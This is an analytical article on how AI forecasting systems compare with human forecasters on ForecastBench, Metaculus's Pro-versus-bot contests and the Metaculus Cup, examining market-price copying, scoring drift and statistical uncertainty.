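The human forecasters saw prices too. One question in the 2024 survey of the public, which Karger and colleagues reproduce, asked whether a politician in a G20 country would blame a deepfake for losing a major election before 2025. The survey showed the latest Metaculus forecast, 29%, above the answer box. Dominus found that all 90 market questions in the human set included such a figure, and that superforecasters referred to it in their written reasons. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The superforecasters' score on market questions therefore also partly reflects the accuracy of the market.

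### What copying the price would score

In *The Copier Line*, published with its code in August 2026, Dominus calculated the score of someone who submits the shown price unchanged. Forecasters see the price from the day the institute draws up the question set, which is ten days before forecasts are due, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. For scoring, the institute uses the price on the due date, which is more accurate because traders have had ten more days of news. On 3,175 resolved questions, the shown price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the due-date price 0.0767, a difference of 0.0076.

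On the adjusted scale, copying the due-date price would score exactly 0, and copying the shown price scores about +0.0076, slightly worse. Adding back the average difficulty in August, 0.0769, and converting to the Brier Index gives:

(1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) × 100 = 70.93

| Forecast | Adjusted Brier score | Brier Index | Points above the shown price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | 76.6 | 5.67 |
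| Superforecasters (median) | −0.0173 | 75.6 | 4.67 |
| Due-date price | 0 | 72.26 | 1.33 |
| Shown price | +0.0076 | 70.93 | 0 |

On these questions, a forecaster can get an index of 70 by copying the market price shown, without doing any forecasting. Always answering 50% gets an index of 50. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than the shown price. The superforecasters and Cassi both scored better.

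The prompts did not include the due-date market price, but an AI team could look it up on the day, as Dominus acknowledges. The safer standard for AI teams is therefore 72.26, even though Dominus writes elsewhere in the analysis that nobody could reach that score by copying, because no participant saw the due-date price. Cassi's system still scored more than four points above 72.26.

Dominus's account of the scoring agrees with the institute's own. Bastani and colleagues had described using the market's Brier score to measure a question's difficulty. But Dominus says the institute fills in questions that an entrant leaves blank with 50%, while Karger and colleagues say it uses the crowd's forecast, so that nobody would gain an advantage merely by collecting prices from the websites. The institute may have changed the rule since 2024. The discrepancy doesn't affect Dominus's results, which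 leave out all filled-in forecasts.

The score of 70.93 applies only to this pool of questions on this date. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes another AI forecaster, reports that copying the shown price scored about 81.5 on its own selection of ForecastBench questions. A system that scored 78 would do much better than copying the price on the first set of questions but worse on the second.

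### How the changing index hid AI progress

The score for copying the due-date price also changes over time. It fell from 76.31 to 72.26 between April and August 2026. Over the same months, the average difficulty that the institute adds back rose by 37%, which lowered the superforecasters' index although they made no new forecasts. Their lead over the copier shrank from 3.99 index points to 3.34, but stayed at 0.0173 in Brier points. The index is based on a square root, so the same Brier difference equals fewer index points when the average error is larger.

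This drift also hid most of the AI systems' progress. The best AI score on market questions rose only from 75.8 in April, according to Good Judgment, to 76.6 in August. The April score corresponds to an adjusted score of about +0.0024, slightly worse than the market, while Cassi's adjusted score of −0.0220 in August was clearly better. On the August scale, the April leader would have scored about 71.8, so the best AI score rose by nearly five points in four months, while the superforecasters' score did not change. Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score, which doesn't drift, and marking the copier's score on the leaderboard.

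### Testing 527 entries against the market

Some entries will beat the market by luck, because of the questions they happened to face. To account for this, Dominus ran a bootstrap on the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. For each entry, the bootstrap redrew its questions at random, with repeats, and recalculated its average score 2,000 times to estimate how much the average might have varied with different questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

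The correction is necessary because a 95% interval is wrong 5% of the time, half of that in each direction. If all 527 entries were exactly as accurate as the market, about 13 would still appear significantly better. But 437 were significantly worse by ordinary 95% intervals, leaving 90 that might be as accurate as the market. If all 90 were, about two would appear significantly better by luck alone. The two that did were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median.

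Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false results among those it accepts, here to 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank. With 527 tests, the limit is 0.05 × 1/527, or about 0.0001, for the smallest p-value, 0.05 × 2/527 for the second, and so on. The method accepts every result up to and including the last one whose p-value is within its limit. The smallest p-value, Cassi's, was 0.004, about forty times its limit. The superforecasters' was 0.017 and the next entry's was 0.035, so none passed. On the losing side, hundreds of entries had tiny p-values, which raised the limit to about 0.04 and made the corrected count of losers, 442, slightly higher than the uncorrected 437.

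The finding that nobody beat the market is weaker than it sounds. With 2,000 random draws, the bootstrap cannot produce a p-value below 0.0005, which is above the correction's threshold for the smallest p-value. At least six entries would have had to reach 0.0005 for any of them to pass, so one forecaster could not have passed alone, however good it was. Dominus mentions this problem for a stricter correction, but it also applies to this one.

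Dominus says 442 of the 527 entries did worse than the price they were "handed", but the test uses adjusted scores, which compare them with the price on the due date. Someone who copied the shown price would also lose to the due-date price on average. Fewer entries were probably significantly worse than the price in their prompts, but Dominus doesn't give that number. The 527 entries also come from the institute's full archive of forecasts, which goes back to the models of 2024 and probably includes runs in which the model saw no price, so their high failure rate is little evidence about the best current systems.

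Dominus reports the results for Cassi and the superforecasters without the correction, reasoning that other people had singled them out three weeks earlier. This is sound in principle, because the correction allows for searching 527 results for the best one, which isn't an issue when testing a single forecaster chosen in advance. The reasoning applies well to the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard from the start. It applies less well to Cassi, because the institute named Cassi's system in July for coming top on market questions, and most of the data in Dominus's August test were probably the same data that had put it on top. A cleaner test would use only questions that resolved after the announcement.

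### Runs with and without the price

The institute has often run the same model twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. In the 2024 study by Karger and colleagues, the price improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Brier score on market questions from 0.133 to 0.107. Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs from 30 runs of the institute's own models. The median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. The price helped in 29 of the 30 runs.

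Even with the price, these models scored below the 70.93 they would have earned by repeating it. On average, they moved away from the price in the wrong direction. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, shows the same pattern in the July 2024 round. The price alone had a Brier score of 0.069 on that round's market questions. The best of 130 combinations of model and prompt, GPT-4o with the price, did worse, at 0.100. Of the top 15 combinations, 14 included the price in the prompt.

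Most of these models could not search the web. Without a price, they had little information about events after their training data ended, so an index of 51.5 is a poor guide to how a system with search tools would do. No outside team has published a full set of paired runs, but Cassi has come close. It told Bastani and colleagues in January that its system makes its own forecast and then compares it with the market price. If the two differ significantly, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. The version with this step scored nearly 0.01 Brier points better than the version without it.

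If that is the difference in overall score, the step improved the score on market questions, which make up half of the total, by nearly 0.02 points. The institute's simple models gained roughly 0.13 from being given the price. Cassi's system therefore seems to have got most of its score from its own research, with the market price correcting some of its larger mistakes. This partly answers Good Judgment's complaint, at least for the January version, which uses market prices but doesn't simply copy them.

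### Agreement with the market and information beyond it

For most other entries, only the team that submitted the entry knows what went into the prompt. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with market prices. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard was within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of its questions. Dominus counts such forecasts as "copied" and attributes the half-point threshold to the institute, but the institute reported half a point as GPT-4.5's median distance from the price, not as a definition of copying.

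A close match between a forecast and the market price is weak evidence of copying. About half the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster would end up near the market. Starting from the price and changing it only for a good reason is also a sensible way to forecast. Dominus accepts this and makes no claim about how any entry produced its forecasts.

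The Vaticinus preprint tries to avoid this problem by testing whether a forecast contains information that the market price doesn't. Its authors, who build forecasting systems themselves, fitted one statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone and another that also uses the forecaster's probability. If the forecast adds information, the second model should predict better. They measured the gain as the average improvement in the logarithmic score, minus the small gain that adding any variable produces by chance.

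In the institute's regular tests of leading language models, the gain was about 0.001 per forecast, and it did not grow between 2024 and 2026. For 23 superforecasters in the July 2024 round, it was 0.091, about 75 times as much. In a comparison of the two groups on the same 56 questions, the superforecasters still had an advantage, but its 95% interval was wide, from 0.004 to 0.177.

Some of that advantage may have come from news rather than judgement. The preprint gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on those 56 questions, while Dominus gives it 0.100 on 57 questions from the same round. The preprint probably used the price shown to forecasters, and Dominus the price on the due date. If so, the market became much more accurate in the days between, while the superforecasters were reading the news and most of the language models could not. The superforecasters led the shown price by 0.044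 Brier points but the due-date price by only 0.017, so more than half of their lead would have come from information that the market price also reflected by the deadline.

The preprint's result for language models is also weak evidence about Cassi or xAI, because it comes mainly from models with simple prompts. Systems from outside teams added more, about 0.004 on average, but leaving out the best single round removed nearly all of that. The preprint offers this only as a hint that research adds information and larger models alone do not.

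Another solution is to withhold the price. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a study of training models to search for evidence, withheld it after finding that every model with access to the price moved towards the crowd's forecast without reliably beating it. This happened with Claude Opus 4.5 and with a much smaller model not yet trained to forecast. The researchers concluded that comparing models that can see the market price "measures price-copying, not forecasting".

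ForecastBench's baseline leaderboard also withholds market prices from the models. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year on market questions when they had no price to copy, compared with 0.015 on the tournament leaderboard. They also predicted that it would be hard to keep prices from the models, because a capable model with web access can find the relevant market without being told to. The institute has since told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard.

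## Metaculus professional forecasters against teams of bots

Since 2024 Metaculus has run a contest that avoids two of ForecastBench's problems. Ten of Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, or Pros, answer the same new questions as the bots at the same time, so nobody has to estimate how hard each group's questions were. The questions also come without a market price to copy. The Pros clearly beat the bots in three of the first four seasons. In 2026 their lead shrank to about a point, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

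Wilson (2026) reported the spring result in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* on 2 September, eleven days after de Neufville published his essay, so the result supports his claim with evidence he didn't cite. Metaculus has an interest in the outcome because it sells the services of its Pros, although it also runs tournaments for bot makers.

### The spring 2026 contest

The spring season of FutureEval, Metaculus's series of bot tournaments, ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026. It had 173 bots, more than 60 of them Metaculus's own, and 297 scored questions about events up to the end of May. Each week Metaculus also gave the Pros a random selection of the upcoming questions. This left 99 questions that it could score for both the bots and the Pros.

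Of these, 63 were binary questions, which resolve as yes or no. A typical one from the season asked whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Nine were multiple-choice, where forecasters divide 100% among several options. The other 27 were numeric, such as the average US price of gasoline in April. For these, forecasters spread their probability over a range of values and score well if they put a lot of it near the correct value.

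The Pros had three days for each question, and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of those three days, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from them. The time limit probably didn't hurt the bots much. FutureSearch's system needed only five minutes for Alexander's question about colds, and a bot that starts in the last 90 minutes has the latest news. Metaculus also uses the spot score, which counts only the forecast in place when the question closes, so answering early doesn't raise a score.

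The discussion is a more important advantage because it lets the Pros correct one another's mistakes before the deadline. They can also use AI tools in their research. When Metaculus asked about the tools in 2025, the Pros said learning to work as a team had helped them more. The bots are therefore competing against an experienced team that may have some help from AI, a higher standard than ten people working alone.

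Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans*, the report on the first season, listed the lack of a crowd forecast for bots to copy as one of the contest's strengths. A bot with a search tool can still look for forecasts on similar questions elsewhere. In mid-2025, seven of 19 bot makers who answered a survey said their bots checked for forecasts on similar Metaculus questions or prediction markets. The maker of one of the better bots had tried this and found it didn't help.

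### Choosing the bot team

Metaculus compares one team of bots with one team of Pros. *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* (2024) set out this plan before the first season's results were known, so that no bot could appear better than the Pros merely because Metaculus had tested dozens of bots. The plan also gave less weight to groups of related questions, because ten questions that all depend on one event provide little more evidence than one question.

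In spring 2026, Metaculus ranked the bots on the 198 scored questions that the Pros had not answered and chose the top ten for the team. Ranking them on the questions they shared with the Pros would have favoured bots that happened to be lucky there. Cassi's bot and jonahSingerbot came sixth and tenth on all 297 questions, but laertes and nostreambot took their places in the top ten when the shared questions were excluded.

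For binary questions, Metaculus uses the median of the team members' probabilities as the team's forecast. For multiple-choice questions, it takes medians and adjusts them to add up to 100%. For numeric questions, it averages the members' distributions. It combines the Pros' forecasts in the same way.

This selection is fair to the Pros, but nobody could have assembled the same team in January, because the ranking comes from the season's own results. Only three of its members (manticAI, CumulativeBot and pgodzinai) had been in the mid-2025 team. Anyone using a bot team for real decisions would have had to choose it from earlier results, and might have chosen a weaker one.

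### The head-to-head score

To compare the teams, Metaculus subtracts the Pros' logarithmic score from the bots' and multiplies the difference by 100. When the event happens, this gives:

100 × ln(bot probability / Pro probability)

When the event doesn't happen, the same formula applies to the probabilities the teams gave to it not happening. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

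Metaculus reproduced one question from late 2024, on whether Miami's lowest temperature in December would be at least as high as Anchorage's highest. The bots gave this a 12% chance and the Pros gave it 86%. It was, so the bots scored 100 × ln(0.12/0.86) = −196.9. If Miami's low had fallen below Anchorage's high, they would have scored 100 × ln(0.88/0.14) = +183.8. The season had 96 questions, so this one moved the average by about two points.

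To see what an average score means, suppose that every event has a true chance of 50% and that a perfect forecaster always predicts 50%. A rival who predicts either 30% or 70% at random would average about −9 against the perfect forecaster. A rival who predicts 21% or 79% at random would average about −20, and one who predicts 42% or 58% would average about −1.25.

### Six seasons of results

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots in team |
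|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 9 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 1 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 10 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 10 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 10 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 (estimated) | 10 |

In the first season, the bots overestimated how likely events were. Events to which the bot team gave a 29% chance happened only 12% of the time. The bots' forecasts were also inconsistent. For example, the chance that all cryptocurrencies together would be worth more than $1.5 trillion has to equal the chance of more than $2 trillion plus the chance of between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. On questions of this kind, the bot team's probabilities for the two parts added up to an average of 24% more than its probability for the whole, compared with 2%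 more for the Pros.

By the end of 2024 the best bot was about as well calibrated as the Pros, but it was worse at telling which events would happen. The Pros' average forecast was 44 percentage points higher on questions that resolved yes than on those that resolved no, compared with 26 for the bot. Some of the bot's mistakes came from bad information. It gave Nvidia a 3% chance of ending the year as the world's most valuable company because it used a market value of $1.2 trillion instead of the real $3.6 trillion. The Pros had the right figure and said 72%. The bot gained 124 points from its error because Nvidia didn't finish first.

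Metaculus presented that season's −8.9 as a sign that bots were closing the gap. Readers pointed out that neither the Pros' lead nor the bots' improvement was statistically significant, and one added that a study with a single question could also have found no significant difference. Metaculus agreed that its title had been "a bit dramatic". The gap grew over the next two seasons.

There are at least two plausible reasons for this. Wilson and Bash reported that Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions at the start of 2025, and that bots were bad at them. The new question types can't be the whole explanation, because the bots scored −14.8 on binary questions alone in the spring of 2025, worse than either result from 2024. The second reason is that the Pros had had more practice as a team.

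The gap may also have stayed the same, since a true gap of 15 points in every season would fit inside all four intervals. But the other bots certainly improved relative to one based on GPT-4o, which Metaculus kept entering with only small changes. Its place fell from 4th of 55 to 82nd of 96 within a year.

The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be luck. The bot team gained 18.8 points, and the two intervals together imply a true gain of between about 9 and 28. The Pros had three days per question in 2026, compared with two in 2025, so they weren't working under worse conditions. Better models and better scaffolds probably both contributed. At least one of Metaculus's own bots, which give each model the same short prompt, had always finished in the top ten, but in spring 2026 the best came 18th.

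Wilson found no significant change from spring to summer (p = 0.784). The p-values for the Pros' lead, 0.247 in spring and 0.935 in summer, are not directly comparable because the spring test was one-sided and the summer test two-sided. A two-sided test also counts equally large leads for the bots, so it would give a spring p-value of about 0.49. The results don't come close to showing that the Pros were better in either season, but they don't show that the teams were equal either.

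The summer average is closer to zero than the spring one, but it is also less precise. Its p-value of 0.935 puts it only about 0.08 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.26/0.08, or 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 for spring. The estimated interval in the table comes from this calculation, and the p-value for the change between seasons implies almost the same standard error. Summer's average of −0.26 is therefore compatible with a Pro lead of six points, which spring's interval excludes.

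### Results by type of question

| Type of question | April to June 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 |

The bots gained on the Pros on all three question types, and most on the two where they had done worst. They beat the Pros on numeric questions in spring, which brought the overall score close to zero. On binary and multiple-choice questions together, they trailed by about 2.8 points. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from these figures, particularly the multiple-choice score, which is based on nine questions.

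Numeric questions also give bots a small advantage unrelated to foresight. When the answer must be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus delivers in a month, a bot can raise its score by putting all its probability on whole numbers and none on the values between them. People who draw their forecasts with a mouse can't easily do the same. Metaculus calls such a forecast a "porcupine distribution" and changes the format of these questions when it notices them. Its system also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range. This spares bots the penalty for their worst answers, but the interface for people doesn't allow such forecasts either.

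Metaculus also reports that the Pros had the better score on 64% of the spring questions, but a team can win most of the questions without being more accurate. Suppose the Pros give each of a series of unlikely events a 5% chance, and the bots give each 10%. The Pros gain 100 × ln(0.95/0.90), or 5.4 points, each time an event doesn't happen, and lose 69 each time one does. If about 7% of the events happen, the two teams score about the same, although the Pros win 93% of the questions. Something like this happened in spring, when many of the bots' wins were larger than the Pros' wins. In 2024, at least, the Pros made more extreme forecasts than the bots, which would produce this pattern.

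### Individual bots and Pros

Metaculus also ranked every Pro and every bot individually on the shared questions. In mid-2025 all ten Pros finished above every bot. In spring 2026 Pros took the top nine places. GreeneiBot2, the winner of the main bot tournament, came tenth and one of Preseen's two bots came eleventh, both just ahead of the last Pro. That summer the Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten.

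The ranking adds up peer scores, so it penalises bots that miss questions. Preseen's other bot averaged 23.2 points per question in spring, which would have put it fifth, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished fifteenth. Its average is also very uncertain because it is based on so few questions, and the interval runs from 11 to 35. With 183 entrants, individual places are a weak guide to skill.

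Ordinary models with a simple prompt are much further behind. Metaculus ranks them on a separate leaderboard, and its *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), which covers results up to May, reports that the best was about 16 peer-score points behind the Pros. Metaculus extended the trend in a straight line and projected that such models would overtake the Pros around June 2027. The near-tie in spring was between the Pros and ten of the best scaffolded bots combined.

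Combining forecasts helps when the members of a team make different mistakes. Suppose a Pro gives 75% to each of three events, and all three happen. Each of three bots gives 80% to two of the events and 20% to the third, and each bot makes its mistake on a different event. Each bot scores 6.5 points more than the Pro on two events and 132 points less on the third, which averages to 40 points less per event. But two of the three bots say 80% about each event, so the team's median is always 80%, and the team beats the Pro by 6.5 points per event. If all three bots had made their mistake on the same event, the median for that event would have been 20%, and the team would have done no better than a single bot.

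The spring results fit this explanation. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, so adding even one more good bot closed much of the gap. Combining forecasts helps the Pros too, but probably by less, because they have already read one another's reasoning. A rough comparison supports this. GreeneiBot2's average peer score was about two points below the average Pro's, while the top bot was 4.5 points behind the Pro team, so combining seems to have improved the Pros' score by two to three points. The ten-bot team scored more than three points higher than the top bot, even though most of its other members were weaker than that bot.

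### Why very large teams did worse

In spring, teams started to get worse beyond about ten bots, and the decline levelled off at around 50 bots. In summer, a team of the top ten bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08, about as far behind the Pros as the best nine bots were in the first season.

Metaculus attributes this to each extra bot being less skilled than the last. Taking the median limits the effect of a few bad forecasts, but in a team of 274 the good bots are a small minority, so the median is roughly an ordinary bot's forecast. Many of the weaker bots probably also make the same mistakes. In spring, more than a third of the entrants were Metaculus's own, with nearly identical prompts and often the same news service, and some used models long out of date. Adding more of these bots doesn't help if most of them miss the same news story.

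The best team size depends on how far the leading bots are ahead of the rest. At the end of 2024, a single bot, pgodzinai, did better on the selection questions than any team that included it, so Metaculus's rules at the time produced a team of one. In spring 2026, none of the top ten bots was clearly better than the others. A team of four had the highest score against the Pros, but the differences among the small teams could easily be due to luck. Choosing four for that reason would mean selecting and scoring the team on the same questions, which Metaculus avoids by selecting its bots on separate ones.

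### How many questions a small gap would require

The 99 shared questions show that the bots have improved a great deal since 2025, but 99 questions are far too few to tell whether the Pros are still slightly better.

The spring 95% interval extends 3.62 points on either side of the average. With 99 questions, that distance is 1.98 standard errors, so the standard error is 3.62/1.98, or about 1.83 points. Multiplying by the square root of 99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points for the score on a single question. Scores therefore vary from question to question far more than the two teams differ on average.

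Suppose that the Pros are really 2 points better. In the earlier example, that is the difference between always saying 50%, correctly, and saying either 40% or 60%. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists, which they call 80% power. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of questions required is:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 18.2 / 2)² ≈ 650

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 99 questions, the chance of detecting a 2-point gap is about one in five, and it reaches 80% when the gap is about 5 points. Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed, so detecting a 1-point gap would take about 2,600. The summer scores seem to have varied more. If that season also had about 100 shared questions, its standard deviation was about 32, and detecting a 2-point gap would take around 2,000 questions.

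Combining the two seasons of 2026, each weighted by its precision, gives a slightly better estimate. The bots trail the Pros by about 1 point, with an interval from roughly −4 to 2. The Pros are most likely still slightly ahead, but a small lead for the bots is also quite possible. A Pro lead of 10 points or more, as in most of the earlier seasons, is not plausible.

At 99 questions a season, Metaculus would need between six and seven seasons to reach 650. Bot makers replace their models much faster than that, so the results would come from a mixture of old and new bots. Metaculus could reach the target in just over two seasons by giving the Pros all 297 questions, but that would triple their work. Ten people would have to research about 20 questions a week for more than three months.

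## The Metaculus Cup, an open contest of people and bots

The Metaculus Cup ranks people and bots individually in one table. Almost anyone can enter, whereas Metaculus chooses the ten Pros it tests against bots. Metaculus (2026) describes the Cup as the site's most popular tournament for people. De Neufville took his tournament evidence from the Cup, including Preseen's third place, but the Cup has few questions and its standings depend heavily on luck.

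### Entry and scoring

The Cup runs three times a year, in spring, summer and fall, for about four months each time. Metaculus adds an average of four questions a week, and more when news breaks. Recent seasons have had fifty or sixty questions, such as who would win the elections in Nepal and whether the United States would attack Iran.

Entry is free and open to people aged 13 or over. Each person may enter only once and may not share an account. Metaculus lets people use AI tools as long as the forecasts reflect their own decisions. Bots can't win any of the $5,000 in prizes, although they can win prizes in Market Pulse, the site's finance contest. Companies that enter bots get publicity and a test against people.

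Entrants can change their forecasts at any time, and Metaculus advises them to do so as news arrives. They can also read one another's comments and see the community forecast, a median of users' probabilities that gives more weight to recent ones. To discourage copying, Metaculus hides the community forecast on many tournament questions for a period after they open.

A forecast stands until the entrant changes it, and its score is weighted by how long it stood. Metaculus gives the example of a question that is open for five days and resolves yes, with scores measured against a constant forecast of 50%. A forecaster enters nothing on the first day, 40% on the second, 70% on the third, which stands through the fourth, and 80% on the fifth. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. The Cup averages peer scores in the same way.

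If a question resolves before its closing date, the remaining days score zero. Without this rule, entrants could exploit questions that can resolve early only as yes, such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. They could raise their scores by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts towards the deadline. The drawback is that a correct forecast may score very little. An entrant who is 30 points ahead on a question scheduled to stay open for thirty days gets only 10 points if the event happens after ten days.

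These rules favour bots, which can repeat their research on every open question each morning. Few people have time to do that.

### Placings from summer 2025 to spring 2026

Mantic, a British AI forecasting company, finished eighth in the summer 2025 Cup, making its bot the first AI system in the top ten. According to *AI Is Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), entrants had expected the leading AI to reach only 40% of the level of the top human forecasters, but Mantic's bot scored above 80%. Ben Wilson of Metaculus cautioned that the contest had only 60 questions. Mantic came fourth in the fall Cup, which ended in January 2026, and Preseen came third in the spring Cup, behind two people.

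Metaculus also reported the results of its own simple bots, which ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in both 2025 Cups and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in spring 2026:

| Cup | Best bot | Simple Metaculus bot | All entrants | Entrants who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 8th (Mantic) | 37th | 551 | 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 4th (Mantic) | 23rd | 539 | 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 3rd (Preseen) | 33rd | 1,130 | 54 |

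The number of entrants makes these placings look better than they are. In summer 2025 the simple bot finished in the top 7% of all entrants, but it was 37th among the 51 who had answered most of the questions. The other 500 had skipped at least a quarter of the questions, and each skipped question scores zero. Mantic's fourth place in the fall was ahead of 99% of the field, but only about 40 of its rivals answered regularly. Fourth is still an excellent result, because people who answer nearly every question for four months are likely to be keen and experienced.

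A bot's placing can also vary when its language model stays the same, as when the simple Gemini bot rose from 37th to 23rd between the two 2025 Cups.

### The standings of 20 August 2026

Near the end of the summer 2026 season, de Neufville published the top five:

| Place | Entrant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes (bot) | 660.6 |
| 2 | benshindel | 620.6 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | 587.6 |
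| 4 | cassi (bot) | 556.7 |
| 5 | manticAI (bot) | 533.0 |

Two more bots were in the next five places. A year earlier, Mantic's had been the only one in the top ten.

Laertes led by 40 points, less than one point per question over fifty questions. A single question can produce a gap that large. If one entrant forecasts 90% throughout and another forecasts 60%, the first gains 100 × ln(0.90/0.60), or about 41 points, on the second if the event happens and loses about 139 if it doesn't. In the separate bot tournament, the maker of nostreambot lost 80 points on one question because of a mistake with units.

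That tournament also gives a rough idea of how uncertain the Cup scores are. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the top ten bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide on average. Those averages came from up to 297 questions. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so with fifty questions the intervals would be about √(297/50) ≈ 2.4 times as wide, or about 21 points. On 20 August, first and fifth place in the Cup were about 2.6 points per question apart.

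This estimate probably exaggerates the uncertainty about who is ahead. Good forecasters tend to gain and lose points on the same questions, so the gap between two of them varies less than either one's score. The Cup also averages scores over time, which may reduce some of the variation. Even so, a lead of less than one point per question is very weak evidence that laertes was a better forecaster than benshindel.

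Entry is also voluntary, so some of the best human forecasters may be missing from any season. The near-tie between the Pro and bot teams that summer is better evidence that the two sides are close.

### Who stayed in the top ten

If skill decided most of the order, the same entrants should rank near the top in each Cup. Astral Codex Ten compared the spring top ten with the standings in July, partway through the summer Cup. Only four entrants appeared in both: the humans benshindel and MarcosO, and the bots manticAI and laertes.

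If the order were pure luck and the same 54 regular entrants competed in both seasons, an average of about two of the spring top ten (10 × 10/54) would appear in the next top ten, and four or more would appear about 7% of the time. If luck played no part and the same ten people and bots were always the best, all ten would return. The actual result is closer to the pure-luck case. However, some of the turnover has other causes, since people drop out and developers change their bots between seasons. The July standings also covered only part of a season, which made them less reliable than a final table.

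An entrant's record over several Cups is much better evidence than a single placing. Mantic's bot was in the top ten in both 2025 Cups, in spring 2026 and on 20 August. If about fifty regular entrants were equally able, a given one would do this about once in 600 tries, and the chance that at least one of them would is below 10%. Mantic's bot is therefore very probably better than most regular entrants. Its record doesn't show that it is better than the best of them, because it has never finished a Cup higher than fourth.

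### Several bots and bolder forecasts

A company that enters more than one bot has more chances of a high placing. Metaculus' separate bot tournament, the *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series Spring 2026* (2026), allows "one prize-eligible bot per user", which suggests that a developer can run others that don't compete for prizes. Preseen had two bots in that tournament. Such a limit would not restrict the number of bots in the Cup, where no bot can win a prize.

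If each of a company's bots has a 10% chance of finishing in the top three, a company with two bots has a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) of getting at least one there, and a company with five has a 41% chance. These figures assume that the bots' results are independent. Bots from the same company probably share research methods and make many of the same mistakes, so the real advantage of entering several is smaller. For the same reason, as more companies enter, the highest-placed bot will tend to finish higher even if no individual bot has improved.

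An entrant who cares only about finishing near the top also has a reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes five independent events each have an 80% chance could report 90% for each. There is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five happen, and exaggerating would then gain 5 × 100 × ln(0.90/0.80), or 59 points, more than laertes's lead in August. Exaggerating loses about 22 points on average, but a company that wants publicity may accept the risk of finishing 60th instead of 30th.

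There is no evidence that any company has done this. Metaculus's prize formula gives people a weaker version of the same incentive. Their share of the money depends on the square of their total score, so doubling the score quadruples the share. Metaculus considers the system "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, but fifty questions may be too few to remove the temptation.

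### The 15% forecast

In July 2026, Metaculus users estimated a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup and a 95% chance that one would win a Cup before 2030. By 20 August a bot was leading. In November, Alexander cited the Cup and ForecastBench to support his claim about top human performance, and linked to a 16 September article in The Economist on AI beating some of the best human forecasters. A bot could beat some of the best forecasters without winning the Cup, and Alexander didn't name the winner in his statement either.

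The 15% forecast has a Brier score of 0.85², or 0.72, if a bot won, and 0.15², or 0.02, if a person overtook laertes. In August, bots held three of the top five places with little time left, which suggests that 15% was too low. A bot's victory alone would not show that the users were poor forecasters, since events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven. But Cup entrants had also underestimated Mantic a year earlier, so they may have been slow to notice how quickly bots were improving.

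Metaculus users could be 95% sure that a bot will win a Cup before 2030 and still expect people to win most of them. If Metaculus keeps to three Cups a year, ten will finish before 2030, counting the summer 2026 contest. If bots had a 15% chance in each, the probability of at least one win would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%. Keeping the chance at 15% for summer 2026 but raising it to an average of about 27% in each of the nine later Cups would bring that probability to 95%.

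## The AIA Forecaster and how a forecasting system is built

Contest standings show which bots are accurate but not why, and most companies keep their designs private. AIA Labs, a research group at the hedge fund Bridgewater, is an exception. In *AIA Forecaster*, published in November 2025, Alur, Stadie and colleagues describe each step of the lab's system and test most of the steps separately. They were testing their own system, mostly on questions whose outcomes were already known.

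The system runs on an ordinary commercial model, OpenAI's o3 in most of the tests, and works in four steps. Ten agents, each a separate run of the model, search the news. Each agent then writes out its reasoning and gives a probability. A supervisor, also a language model, reads the ten forecasts, identifies where they disagree and searches for facts that could settle those disagreements. Finally, a formula moves the forecast away from 50%.

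These are the Brier scores with and without each step on ForecastBench questions from July 2024:

| Step | Without it | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated searches | 0.1230 | 0.1140 | 0.0090 |
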